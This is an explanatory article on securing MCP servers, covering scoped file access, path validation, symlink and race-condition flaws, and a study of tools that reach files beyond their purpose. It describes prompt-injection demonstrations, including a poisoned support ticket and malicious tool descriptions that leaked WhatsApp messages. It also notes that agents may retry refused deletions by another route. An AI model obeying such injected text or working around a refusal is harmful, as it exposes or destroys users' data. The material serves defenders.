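# Sandboxing and hardening MCP servers: scoped file access, refusal of destructive operations, and their limits

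## What an MCP server can do, and where a dangerous call can be stopped

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, released by Anthropic in November 2024, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, which let AI agents (language models that choose and carry out steps on their own) read files, change code repositories, query databases and run commands. Sandboxing a server means limiting from outside what its process can reach. Hardening it means writing and configuring it to refuse requests it should not carry out. Both matter because a language model usually writes the requests, and it can make bad ones by mistake or because an outsider tricked it.

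Much software now depends on MCP. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits, a fourfold increase within the year. Automated builds also download packages, so the figure better reflects how much software includes MCP than how many people use it.

### One request, from the user to the file system and back

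In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an AI application such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code is called the host (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host creates a separate client to maintain the connection to each server. A server can run on a remote machine and communicate over HTTP, or it can run on the user's own computer and exchange messages through standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives every process. The second kind is called a local (stdio) server. One example is the MCP project's Filesystem server, which reads, creates, moves and searches for files.

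The host finds out which tools are available before the user types anything. It reads a configuration file that names the program to start and the directories in which that program should work, then launches the server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry, which it makes available to the model.

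The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the folder itself. When the request arrives, it picks a tool that lists a directory and writes a tool call with the tool's name and, in this case, a path. The host intercepts the call, and the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message. The server's code then asks the operating system for the directory's contents. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks whether the server's process may read that directory and, if so, returns the file names. These pass back through the server and the client to the host, which adds them to the conversation. The model reads them and writes more calls, perhaps one to create an archive folder and another to move old files there, until it reports that the folder is tidy.

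Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. A server with a delete tool receives the tool's name and the file's path, but not the user's request to "tidy this project folder". It can check whether the path is in the right directory, but not whether the user wanted the file deleted. MCP has also had no protocol-level session since the July 2026 version, so a server needs its own record of earlier calls to detect, for example, a fortieth deletion in a row.

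The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), has servers report a failed call as a normal result with an error flag, and recommends that clients pass it to the model so that the model can correct itself and retry. This helps when the model got a date format wrong, but when the server has refused a deletion, it can lead the agent to try a different path, tool or server. A refusal therefore has to hold against repeated, varied attempts, even when nobody is attacking.

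### Why a local server holds all the user's rights

An operating system normally gives a process the rights of the user who started it. A stdio server starts as a subprocess of the host. It typically shares the host's user privileges and security context, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The Filesystem server, for example, runs with the user's account permissions and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand, according to the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers.

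Users following the same guide edit the configuration file to list the directories that the server may access. The host passes these entries to the server as command-line arguments when the server starts, and the kernel does not enforce them. The server's own code must correctly check every path against the list, because nothing else in this standard set-up keeps the server inside those directories.

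Approving a tool call, such as one to move six images, does not limit what the server process can reach while it carries out the call. The guide says that every action needs the user's explicit approval and that users keep full control over what Claude can access. This is a fair description of the tool calls that pass through Claude Desktop, but not of the server process. The approval step is in the host and controls only whether the client sends one message. The server has been running since the application started, and could have read the user's private keys, opened a network connection or changed files in the home directory without a tool call. Even the installation can go unnoticed, because the guide's sample configuration starts the server through `npx`, a program that runs JavaScript packages, with an option that confirms the installation automatically.

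Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats this as the intended trust boundary, not a flaw. It notes that a malicious server already has arbitrary code execution once someone runs it, that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who runs a stdio server with reduced privileges must enforce the isolation themselves. Surveys such as *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describe stdio as a transport for "local process isolation". Separate processes do have separate memory, but if they run under the same account, they can usually still open the same files.

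The principle of least privilege would instead give a program only the access its task needs. A server that tidies one project folder needs to list, create and move files inside that folder, but it doesn't need the user's browser data, the rest of the home directory or the network. Remote servers can also have too much access, because their access depends on the credentials the user gives them. A server with a token for every repository in an account can write to all of them, even if the user had only one in mind.

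### Mistakes, prompt injection and bad servers

The simplest source of harm is the agent's own error. The software company Red Hat warns that, even without malice, a model may decide that an action the user never intended is appropriate. An agent tidying a folder might mistake a directory called `old` for clutter and delete it, when it holds the only copy of last year's data. It might also give the wrong path, or call a tool that overwrites a file instead of one that appends to it.

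Prompt injection has a different cause. The agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The attack works because language models have what the Coalition for Secure AI calls "insufficient boundaries between input data and instructions". For example, the project folder may contain a downloaded document with a line addressed to AI assistants, which the agent reads while deciding where to file the document. The coalition's paper cites a demonstration in which researchers placed such text in a customer support ticket. An AI coding tool connected to a database server could then expose private tables. The server worked as designed, but its access to the database was too broad.

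The server itself can be faulty or malicious. A faulty server might compare paths wrongly or pass an unchecked argument to a command line. A malicious one can misuse the rights it inherited, and it can also manipulate the model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to a client that was also connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. Instructions in the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose the user's messages. The trusted server supplied those messages, so the malicious server needed no access to WhatsApp. Its tool descriptions were harmless at installation and became hostile after its second use.

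Gaire and colleagues argue that MCP blurs the usual line between security (protection against adversaries) and safety (protection against unintended behaviour). A planted document can lead a model to act as if it had authority to delete a database, and a tool parameter that the model invents can send private data to a public log. Their argument holds from the server's side, because a deletion the model chose by mistake and one an attacker prompted may arrive as identical messages. A server can therefore test the path without determining the cause.

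The distinction still affects how strong a defence has to be. A mistaken agent will rarely produce the one oddly formed path that gets past a check, but someone steering an agent can search for it. If the server itself is malicious, the check can't be relied on, because the attacker wrote it.

### Four places to stop a call

A dangerous call can be stopped at four points between the user's request and the disk: the model, the client's approval step, the server's code and the operating system.

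The model can decline to write a dangerous call. Training and instructions make that more likely, and a capable model will often recognise that a request to tidy a folder does not call for emptying it. But a server's author does not choose which model will call it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists overreliance on the model as a separate threat, where developers ship overly permissive tools assuming the model will use them safely. Its reasons are that injected text can manipulate even capable models, that models misjudge, and that a user can swap in a weaker model without the same safeguards.

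At the approval step, the host shows the user the proposed call and waits for a response. This step is valuable in principle because only the user knows for certain what the request was for. But it works only if the user reads and understands the arguments, and people who see many such prompts start to approve them by reflex. Hosts also generally let users turn the prompt off.

A server-side check applies to every call that reaches it, whichever model wrote the call and whether or not a human approved it. The check can reject a path outside the allowed directories, or the server can offer no delete tool. These protections work only if the server is trustworthy and its check is correct.

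The operating system can refuse the file operation itself. This helps only if someone has first given the server fewer rights than the user has, for example through a container or kernel rules for that process. The refusal then doesn't depend on the server's code, but it is coarse, because a kernel rule that lets the server write to the project folder also lets it overwrite every file there.

The model and the user have some idea of what the request was for, but both can be fooled. The server's code and the kernel apply their rules to the request more consistently, but without taking its purpose into account. The four places offer the following against each source of harm.

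| Where the call can stop | Agent's own mistake | Prompt injection | Faulty or malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Often helps; a more careful model errs less | Unreliable, since the injected text acts on the model | Little help; the model sees descriptions and results, not the server's code |
| Client's approval step | Helps if the user reads the call and spots the error | Helps if the user notices a call that may look routine | Covers only calls the client sends, not what the process does by itself |
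| Server's code | Stops calls that break a rule the server can test | Stops them if the check withstands arguments chosen to evade it | No help if the server is malicious; a faulty server may lack the very check it needs |
| Operating system | Stops access outside the granted area, not errors inside it | Stops access outside the granted area, not misuse inside it | Limits the process itself, but not instructions it passes to the model |

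The bottom right cell shows why sandboxing gets so much attention for local servers. Of the four, only the operating system restrains a server that ignores its own rules. The WhatsApp demonstration shows the limit of that restraint. A sandbox around the malicious server would not have stopped its tool descriptions from reaching the model, and the model could still have used the trusted server's tools.

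### What the protocol leaves to implementers

MCP makes almost none of this an enforceable requirement. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as arbitrary code execution and states that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking one. But that "must" is in lower case, and the specification treats such words as binding only when they are capitalized. The protocol's tools page does use capitals when it states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call, but "SHOULD" is a recommendation. Servers, by contrast, "MUST" validate all inputs and implement proper access controls, though the developer of a server that deletes files decides what counts as proper.

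This is because a protocol fixes only the form of messages. Messages are still valid when the client never consults the user or the server checks nothing. The specification states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

The NSA bases its guidance on that concession. It finds that tying a session to an identity is optional, that many implementations have no authentication, and that those that have it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. MCP also has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts, so one component cannot easily verify what another is allowed to do.

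It also criticizes approval workflows for problems other than missing prompts. Some implementations cannot record approvals as rules. Once a user has accepted a server, that server can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval, so a service that was harmless at review can later reach sensitive resources. In the update sequence given in the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server announces that its tools have changed, and the host fetches the new list and updates what the model can use. The sequence includes no step for the user to review the changes.

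The agency supports its "many" and "often" with individual cases and published research, but does not say how common each weakness is. Its guidance also predates the July 2026 release, which brought MCP's authorisation rules closer to those that companies use for their other systems. This change helps to settle who may call a remote server, but does not reduce a local server's rights.

Most of the remedies in the guidance are long-established security practices. The NSA advises organisations to prefer maintained servers, place components in separate trust zones, filter outgoing connections and log every tool invocation with its exact parameters. It also advises that servers check arguments against both a schema and the context in which they will be used, because a well-formed argument can still trigger an unintended file operation.

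Its advice for tool execution is to "constrain and sandbox". Organisations should treat any execution that MCP triggers as potentially high-risk and isolate each tool with operating system mechanisms, such as AppContainers on Windows or seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux on Linux. They should also explicitly deny a server access at runtime to any sensitive file system or internal network it doesn't need. The Coalition for Secure AI is stricter about servers that open files, run commands or make network connections on the host machine, and says these should always run in a sandbox. The Filesystem server in the tidying example doesn't meet that standard when started exactly as its installation guide describes, because it runs without a sandbox.

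## Giving a server its directories and checking every path

Without a sandbox, the Filesystem server relies on comparing each requested path with its list of allowed directories. The list is meant to cover the directories where the user wants the server to operate, along with everything below them. This protection can fail if the list does not contain what the user thinks it does, or if the comparison accepts a path that leads outside the allowed directories.

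### Start-up arguments, roots and mounted folders

The simplest way to set the list is at start-up, through command-line arguments that the host takes from its configuration file. In a 2025 copy of the source code, kept in Glama's directory of MCP servers, the server replaces a leading tilde with the path of the home directory and turns each entry into an absolute path. It also follows any symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another file or directory, so the list holds the real location of each directory. If an entry does not exist or is not a directory, the server exits with an error.

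Roots let the client supply the list of directories instead. A root is a directory that the client identifies as relevant to the user's work and sends to the server as a `file://` address. The Filesystem server requests the client's roots right after the two connect and again whenever the client reports a change. The server's README, which kundro's *Filesystem MCP Server* reproduces, recommends this method because the directories can change without a restart.

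The start-up list is a default rather than a limit, because any roots the client sends replace it entirely. If the configuration file names `/work/app` and the client sends `/work` as its only root, the server accepts paths anywhere in `/work`, including every other project there. The replacement can also narrow access. If the file names two folders and the client sends only one of them, the agent loses access to the other.

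How much this matters depends on which directories the client sends. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code sends the directory where the user launched the session and any working directories the user has added since. The user chose all of these, but perhaps not to give servers access to them. Someone who launches Claude Code in the home directory to fix one settings file gives the whole home directory to any server that takes its list of allowed directories from roots.

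The server replaces its list of allowed directories only if the client sends at least one valid root. If the client sends none, or the request fails, the server logs the problem and keeps its existing list. If the server was started without directories and the client does not support roots, the server reports an error and cannot operate. Because the allowed directories depend on both the server and the client, the configuration file is a less reliable guide to them than the server's `list_allowed_directories` tool, which returns the current list.

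Another file server, rust-mcp-filesystem, makes different choices. Glama's *CLI Command Options* shows client roots as disabled unless the user enables them at start-up, and writing is also off by default. With these defaults, the directory list set at start-up is a real limit because the client cannot change it.

The Filesystem server's README also describes a set-up in which the host runs the server in a Docker container, a process with its own view of the file system. The host mounts each chosen folder under `/projects`, as read-only if necessary. The server receives `/projects` as its one allowed directory and checks paths against it as usual. But the rest of the user's disk is absent from the container, so a wrong list of allowed directories does less damage. If a root names the user's home directory, the server still can't reach it, because that directory doesn't exist in the container.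 At worst, a badly chosen root exposes the container's own system files.

### How the specification changed its account of roots

In an earlier version of the specification, dated 25 November 2025, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* opened with the statement that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate within the filesystem". The same page only recommended that servers validate paths against the roots and respect the boundaries, so a server that ignored every root still conformed to the protocol.

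The version of 28 July 2026 instead calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the Model Context Protocol page adds that the protocol does not make servers stay within them. Its recommendations to servers on respecting roots and validating paths have not changed, so the protection is no weaker than before, only described more accurately.

The July version also deprecates roots. Van Gent (2026) proposed this in April, in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, because few clients and servers used roots, servers could ignore them, and there were more explicit ways to give a server its working directory. Van Gent also expected a small security gain, because roots reveal part of the layout of the user's disk, which a server could use to look for files outside the intended area. The gain is slight for a local server, since it can already explore the disk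 with the user's rights.

Roots remain in the specification for at least twelve months after the July 2026 release, so the earliest they can be removed is the end of July 2027. Until then, their behaviour depends on which protocol version the client and server agree on. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, part of the documentation for the official Python development kit, roots still work as before in sessions that use the November 2025 version or an older one. In a session on the July 2026 version, a server cannot send its own requests to the client, so trying to fetch the roots the old way produces a warning and then an error. The server can still reply to a tool call by asking for the roots as further input, and the client then repeats the call with the roots attached. The notification that the roots have changed no longer exists.

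Updating the host could therefore change a server's scope without anyone touching the configuration. Under the older protocol, a server may work in the directories that the client sends. Under the newer one, if nobody has rewritten its roots code, it probably has only its start-up list of directories, which may be wider or narrower than the client's.

In May 2026, Adobe's developer guide *Using roots to enforce scope* still recommended roots as "strict security boundaries". Its advice to choose narrow directories and leave out credentials and source code is sensible, but narrow roots restrict a server only if its code checks them. Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, from the documentation for the official TypeScript SDK, calls roots "advisory boundaries, not an access grant". The SDK does not enforce the list of roots on either the client or the server.

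The specification recommends that existing software switch to tool parameters, resource URIs (addresses of data the server offers) or server configuration. All three work equally well for telling a server where the user is working, but they differ as ways of limiting the server because different parties choose the value. The model writes the arguments of a tool call. If the agent has confused two folders, the `directory` argument names the wrong one, and if injected text is steering the agent, an attacker has in effect picked the directory. A resource URI has much the same weakness, since it arrives with the request.

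A boundary has to be fixed outside the conversation, either in the server's configuration or by the operating system. Configuration includes environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. Claude Code sets one, `CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR`, to the project's root directory and does not change it when the user adds directories during a session. Anthropic's documentation nevertheless recommends roots for servers that keep a list of allowed directories. Replacing roots with a tool parameter removes the limit unless the server also checks the parameter against a configured list.

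### What a sound path check does

Once the list of allowed directories is fixed, the server has to decide whether each requested path leads to a file inside one of them. It cannot tell from the text of the path alone, because different paths can lead to the same file. A sound check first resolves the path to its actual location, then compares that location with the allowed directories.

1. Expand shorthand, such as a tilde for the home directory.
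2. Make the path absolute, by attaching a relative path to a known starting directory.
3. Normalise it, removing each `.` and applying each `..`, which stands for the directory above.
4. Resolve symbolic links in every part of the path, to get the real location.
5. Compare the result with the real location of each allowed directory, one whole path component at a time.
6. If the file does not exist yet, resolve and compare its parent directory, then add the new file's name.
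7. Refuse the request if any other error occurs along the way.

In this example, a server has `/work/app` as its only allowed directory and receives four requests: one for an ordinary file, one that uses `..` to leave the directory, one for a neighbouring folder with a similar name, and one that passes through `shared`, a symbolic link inside the allowed directory that points to `/work/private`. The table shows the result of each request under four checks, each stricter than the one to its left.

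| Requested path | Text begins with `/work/app` | Same, after normalising | Whole components, after normalising | Whole components, after resolving links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/work/app/notes.txt` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `/work/app/../private/notes.txt` | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/work/app-old/notes.txt` | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/work/app/shared/notes.txt` | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

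The `..` path and the link both lead to `/work/private/notes.txt`. Normalising the `..` path is enough to show that it leaves the project. The server can't detect the link from the text of the last request, so it has to look up `shared` in the file system. The neighbouring folder's path is ordinary, and it passes the two weaker checks only because the folder's name begins with the same letters as the project folder's.

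Any of these requests can occur without an attacker. An agent looking for an earlier version of a file might well try `/work/app-old`, and developers often put links to shared data in their projects.

The official Python kit includes a function, `safe_join`, that performs most of these checks and is documented in Model Context Protocol's *path_security*. It takes a base directory and a requested path, resolves them together and raises an error if the result lies outside the base. It rejects absolute paths before joining because Python, when joining `/data` and an absolute path, silently discards `/data` and returns only the absolute path. It also rejects null bytes, which Python's path functions accept but the operating system does not. The Filesystem server accepts absolute paths, which is also safe if it checks where they lead.

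Rejecting every path that contains two dots would be simpler, but it would refuse harmless names such as `1.0..2.0`, as well as `a/../b`, which never leaves its starting directory, and it would miss symbolic links. The kit has a text-only function that handles dots better by counting how far a path climbs and rejecting it only if it rises above the starting point. The documentation still directs developers to `safe_join` for file access.

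Windows complicates path checks. It strips trailing dots and spaces from file names, so two different strings can name one file. A path that begins with a single backslash looks absolute but is relative to the current drive, as Neil (2025) points out in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article about file handling in Go. Some names, such as `COM1`, refer to devices rather than files. A check tested only on Linux may therefore fail on Windows.

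The server also needs to process its list of allowed directories the same way it processes requested paths. On macOS, for instance, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`. If a user allows `/tmp/project` and the server resolves links only in requests, it will refuse every file in that folder. This error is safe, but problems like it lead people to allow a much wider directory or switch the check off.

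Relative paths cause a similar problem. By default, the operating system resolves them against the server's working directory, which the host chooses and the user may never see. On Windows it can be a system folder. The server then refuses an agent's request for `notes.txt`, even though the file is in the project. The server can avoid this by resolving relative paths against an allowed directory.

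Normalising a path before resolving its links can cause a more serious error. Suppose a tool receives `/work/app/shared/../notes.txt`, where `shared` is a link to `/work/private`. Normalising the text cancels `shared` against `..` and gives `/work/app/notes.txt`, which is inside the project. A Unix kernel given the original string follows the link first, then goes up one level from `/work/private` and opens `/work/notes.txt`, which is outside. A server that checks the normalised path but opens the original string can therefore open a file it never checked. To prevent this, the check should return the path it approved, and the tool should use only that path. Each tool in the Filesystem server does this by passing its argument to `validatePath` and using the path it returns.

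A server cannot resolve the path of a file that does not exist yet, so it usually checks the parent directory instead. This check can miss a symbolic link inside the project that points to a nonexistent file outside it. Resolving the link fails in the same way as resolving a new file name, and the link's parent directory is inside the project, so the check passes. Writing to the path then creates a file outside the project. To prevent this, the server must test whether the last component of the path is a link, or write in a way that never follows one.

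Finally, the server has to check every path a tool touches, not only those in the request. Moving a file involves a source and a destination, and reading several files involves one path for each. A recursive search is the hardest case because the request contains only the starting directory and the server finds the other paths itself.

In September 2026, Eve, which signs its reports as an automated security researcher, reported a flaw of this kind in another file server, *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*. The server refused to read a file through a link that led outside its permitted directories, but a search returned the same file's contents. The developer had written a working check for links but applied it only to the search's starting point. The fix is to resolve each entry as the search reaches it and check that it is inside a permitted directory. Eve found that the reference Filesystem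 server, which has about 2.8 million downloads a month by its count, already does this, as do two of the other file servers it examined. It concluded that the flaw was not systemic. The sample was small, but it shows that checking every entry is practical.

Some servers leave out a step. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-67364* (2026) concerns version 3.4.0 of fast-filesystem-mcp. The server's check normalised paths but never resolved symbolic links, so it corresponds to a weaker column of the table. The advisory appeared in January 2026, six months after a fix was published for the reference server's own symbolic link defect.

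### Two defects in the reference server

That repair followed a report by Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate. Beber recounts in *EscapeRoute* that he found two defects in the reference server's path check on 30 March 2025 and reported them the same day. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May, and version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July, fixed both defects. They are listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-53110 and CVE-2025-53109.

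CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server normalised each path and then tested whether it began with the text of an allowed directory, as in the second check in the table. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes the result as access to unintended files where "the prefix matches an allowed directory". A user who allowed `/work/app` also allowed `/work/app-old` and any other neighbour whose name began with `app`. Comparing whole path components fixes this, because `app` then matches only `app`.

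A second researcher found the same error by reading the public source code and reported it on 1 June 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*. Anthropic was already tracking the error, and the researcher later found the fix in the large rewrite that added support for roots. That release both corrected the comparison and let clients replace the list.

CVE-2025-53109 let symbolic links bypass the server's check for them. The server resolved each link and raised an error if the target was outside the allowed directories. But this check was inside a block of code whose error handler was written for files that do not exist yet. The handler caught the error, treated it as a missing file, and checked the parent directory of the link instead of the target's. The link's parent was inside the allowed directories, so the check passed and returned the original path, and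 the tool followed the link to the target outside.

To fix this kind of defect, the handler should run the parent check only when the error is that the file was not found. Any other error, including the server's own refusal, should end the request. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) classifies the defect as "link following", while the other entry is classified as path traversal. Both defects affect releases up to 0.6.2 and releases from 2025.1.14 until the fix.

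The databases rate the severity of the defects differently. GitLab scores each at 9.6 out of 10, or critical, on version 3.1 of the standard severity scale. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), from a database of flaws in open-source software, use version 4.0 and score each at 7.3, or high. Version 4.0 has a field for conditions that must already hold before an attack can work, and both OSV scores use it. The field fits these defects because the comparison error mattered only if a suitably named neighbour existed or someone could create one, and the link error mattered only if there was a link to follow.

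The Filesystem server has no tool that creates symbolic links, so a link has to come from elsewhere. It could come from an archive the user unpacked, a folder that another person synchronises, or a program with its own access to the disk. Beber showed that when such a link existed, the defect gave read and write access to files anywhere the server's account could reach, which made it possible to run code the next time the user logged in.

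In the same tests, Claude compared the directory it had just opened with the output of `list_allowed_directories`, found that the two did not match, and described this as a possible security vulnerability. The diagnosis was correct, but Claude made it after the access had taken place.

### Between the check and the opening of the file

Even a correct check can be bypassed, because the server checks the path and opens the file in separate operations. The server resolves `/work/app/src/notes.txt`, finds that it is inside the allowed directory and approves it. When the server then opens the file, the operating system looks up every component of the path again. If another program has replaced `src` with a link in the meantime, the server opens a file that it never checked. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The `safe_join` documentation warns about it, describing the function's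 own check for links as "point-in-time".

For many programs the risk is small. Neil considers it sufficient to validate paths before use when no attacker has access to the local file system. An agent that merely makes mistakes is very unlikely to swap a directory for a link within the right fraction of a second. The risk is more serious when an agent has a file server and another way to change the disk, such as a tool that runs commands or a build script that came with a downloaded project. Someone who controls that script can run it in a loop until the timing is right.

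The Filesystem server narrows the gap when it writes. Its code, which Glama's *write_file* reproduces, first tries to create the file in exclusive mode, in which the operating system refuses if anything already has that name, even a link to a missing file. In that case, the server writes the new content to a temporary file with a random name in the same directory, then renames it over the old one. Renaming is atomic, so other programs see either the old file or the complete new one. It also does not follow links, so if someone has put a link at that location since the check, the rename replaces the link and leaves the file it points to untouched.

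This protects only the last component of the path. If someone replaces a directory further up, both the temporary file and the rename go to the wrong place. `O_NOFOLLOW`, a flag that makes the operating system refuse to open a link, has the same limit. Writing to a temporary file and renaming it also doesn't protect reads, where a swapped link can expose a private file without changing anything on disk.

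To close the gap, the server must check the path and open the file in one operation. Linux has supported this since kernel version 5.6 through the `openat2` system call, described in its manual page, *openat2(2)*. The server opens the allowed directory once and keeps the handle, which refers to the directory itself rather than its name. For each request, it gives the kernel that handle, a relative path and the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The kernel then follows the path and rejects the call if any step leaves the directory.

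In the earlier example, a request for `shared/notes.txt` reaches the link to `/work/private`, and the kernel returns an error. If another program replaces `src` with a link pointing outside the allowed directory during the lookup, the kernel applies the same rule to the new link. If a directory moves while the kernel is processing a `..` and the kernel cannot rule out an escape, it returns a different error, and the server may try again. When the call succeeds, the server reads or writes through a handle to the open file. It never looks up the path again, so later changes to the directories do not affect which file it uses.

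The flag rejects every absolute link, even one that points back into the allowed directory, so some legitimate projects will produce errors. Another flag, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the allowed directory as the top of the file system and interprets absolute links from there. This keeps the server inside the directory but may lead it to a different file from the one the link's creator meant. `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses all links, and the manual page warns against using it indiscriminately because links are so common. None of these three flags stops the server from crossing mount points, where another part of the file system is attached, but `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` does.

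The manual page presents `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and its related flags as a way for trusted programs to handle untrusted paths. The server has to request the restriction on each call, so a malicious server can leave it out, and a developer can forget it in one tool. Deleting and renaming do not go through `openat2`, so for those a server can open the parent directory with the flag and then act on a bare file name relative to the handle. None of these methods can tell a hard link from an ordinary file, because a hard link is a second name for the same file and not a pointer to another path.

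How easily a developer can use this approach depends on the programming language. Go has had a ready-made version, `os.Root`, since release 1.24 in early 2025. It allows links only if they stay inside the directory, and it did not yet support renaming when Neil wrote. Python can open files relative to a directory handle, but Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* notes that developers have to assemble the full procedure themselves. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of the Linux flag.

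The reference Filesystem server runs on Node.js, whose file functions do not include the `openat` family. Neil notes that this is why even Go's safe version is still vulnerable to the race on Node.js. A developer could add the missing calls through an extension in another language, but this would complicate installation. Otherwise, Snyk advises Node.js developers to acknowledge the limitation and put further defences behind the check, such as AppArmor or SELinux rules that the kernel applies to the whole process.

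## Tools that reach files outside their stated purpose

A path check can only compare a file's path with a boundary that someone has already chosen. The Filesystem server's boundary is its list of allowed directories. Many other servers open files while doing another job, such as recording changes to source code, converting documents or saving notes, and their developers may never have written down which files each tool needs.

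Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that accept file paths their purpose does not justify. They call the problem filesystem capability laundering, because the file access happens under the name of a harmless-sounding tool. For example, a user who approves a call to a tool described as adding files to a Git repository expects it to touch files in that repository. But a local server normally runs with all the user's rights, so unless its code checks the path, the tool can also add a private key from the home directory. The key's contents can then reach the model in an ordinary response.

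### What a tool can reach and what it needs

Huang and colleagues define the problem by comparing two sets of file operations. The definition uses four terms:

- E(t, a) is the set of effects that tool t has on files when called with arguments a. Each effect pairs a file with either "read" or "write". The file is the one the server actually opens, after the operating system has followed any links.
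- A(t) is the set of arguments that an outsider can steer through material the agent reads.
- Reach(t) combines the effects E(t, a) for every a in A(t). It therefore contains everything that steerable arguments can make the tool read or write.
- B(t; d) is the permitted set: the reads and writes that the tool's name, description and argument schema justify in a particular deployment d. The deployment includes the server's version, its launch configuration, the folder the user meant it to work in and the state of the disk at the start.

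A tool launders file access when

Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)

A tool reaches outside its stated purpose if its reachable set includes even one effect that is not in the permitted set. For example, if the Git tool may read and write anything in `/work/app` and may also read its own program libraries, then reading a key in the home directory is a violation, and so is writing to one of the libraries.

The permitted set depends on the deployment, so the same access can be a violation in one tool and normal in another. A general file tool, for example, may read the key if the user has authorised it for the whole disk. The definition leaves out behaviour that no argument can change, and the study excludes servers whose code an attacker has altered. In practice, the definition also covers mistakes by a confused agent, which can write the same argument that an attacker would have chosen.

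The intended boundary, B, is hard to determine. Huang and colleagues treat a launch option that names a directory, a documented workspace or an existing containment check as strong evidence of it. A constant in the code that names a storage folder is weaker evidence, since it shows where the developer meant to keep files but does not restrict access. A tool's name is weaker still. For example, `read_build_log` suggests that the tool should read only logs, but not where the logs are.

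A tool can violate its boundary while matching its description. For example, the description "adds files to the repository" is accurate even if the files come from elsewhere on the disk. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine a different problem, where the code does something its description omits or contradicts. They avoid attributing such mismatches to malice, because outdated documentation can cause them.

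### From 21,097 listings to 150 confirmed cases

Huang and colleagues collected server listings from nine registries and narrowed them down in stages. The unit being counted changes along the way, so the last number is not a fraction of the ones above it.

| Stage | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued | 21,097 | Listings |
| Local and open-source, so the team tried to start them | 7,222 | Servers |
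| Classified by function and file access | 4,806 | Servers |
| Produced results in static analysis | 4,292 | Servers |
| Flagged for at least one possible flaw | 2,818 | Servers |
| Confirmed by execution | 150 | Pairs of a tool and an access policy |

A language model read each server's tool descriptions, sorted the server into functional categories and noted whether its tools took paths or read and wrote files. It found 787 servers, 16.4% of those classified, that could handle files but were not categorised as file servers. This mismatch is weak evidence of a flaw, since a server that gives an agent long-term memory, for example, has to save that memory somewhere. Huang and colleagues use the mismatch only as a coarse signal for further review.

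Static analysis examines source code without running it. Here, a language model identified the tools in each repository, traced their path arguments to the point where the code opens a file, and looked for validation along the way. This produced 10,304 findings in the 2,818 flagged servers. The team then narrowed these to candidates that it could run locally and that seemed likely to return a file's contents to the client.

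### Three runs for each case

Execution required a concrete version of the permitted set. For each candidate, a language model drafted an access policy that typically let the server read and write its working directory and only read its program files and libraries. The researchers placed a file of fake credentials outside the policy and an ordinary file inside it. They then ran the server in three ways:

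1. **Unconfined misuse.** The tool receives a call for the fake credentials, with no sandbox. The response has to contain them.
2. **Confined normal use.** The tool does its proper job on the ordinary file, inside a sandbox that enforces the policy. The job has to succeed without a denial.
3. **Confined misuse.** The researchers repeat the misuse call inside the sandbox. The response must not contain the credentials.

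Each run rules out a different mistake. The misuse run without the sandbox shows that the call is well formed, so a malformed call can't explain a failure inside the sandbox. The normal run inside the sandbox shows that the server still works there, which rules out the possibility that the sandbox blocked the misuse only by breaking the server. On its own, the misuse run without the sandbox would show that the tool can return the file, but not that the tool can do its job without that access.

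In 136 of the 150 cases, the evidence is direct because the planted text appeared in the unconfined response but not in the confined one. In the other 14, the evidence is indirect, such as a changed response or a file written to disk. In some cases the confined server returned nothing useful and reported no denial, so the response alone does not show which operation the sandbox blocked.

Huang and colleagues conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces" least privilege without disrupting normal use. Their test supports a narrower conclusion. Only cases that passed all three runs were counted, so the sandbox was certain to contain all 150. The result does show that each of these tools could perform a normal task under a policy that stopped the tested misuse, and that the servers had access this task did not need.

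### Missing checks and flawed checks

Of the 10,304 static findings, 36.4% concerned paths that the code did not validate at all. Another 61.6% fell under four rules for defences that a request can bypass. These cover path-prefix comparisons (the error that let neighbouring folders through in the reference Filesystem server), lists of forbidden strings, symbolic-link races, and traversal through URLs. The remaining 2% came from more specialised rules.

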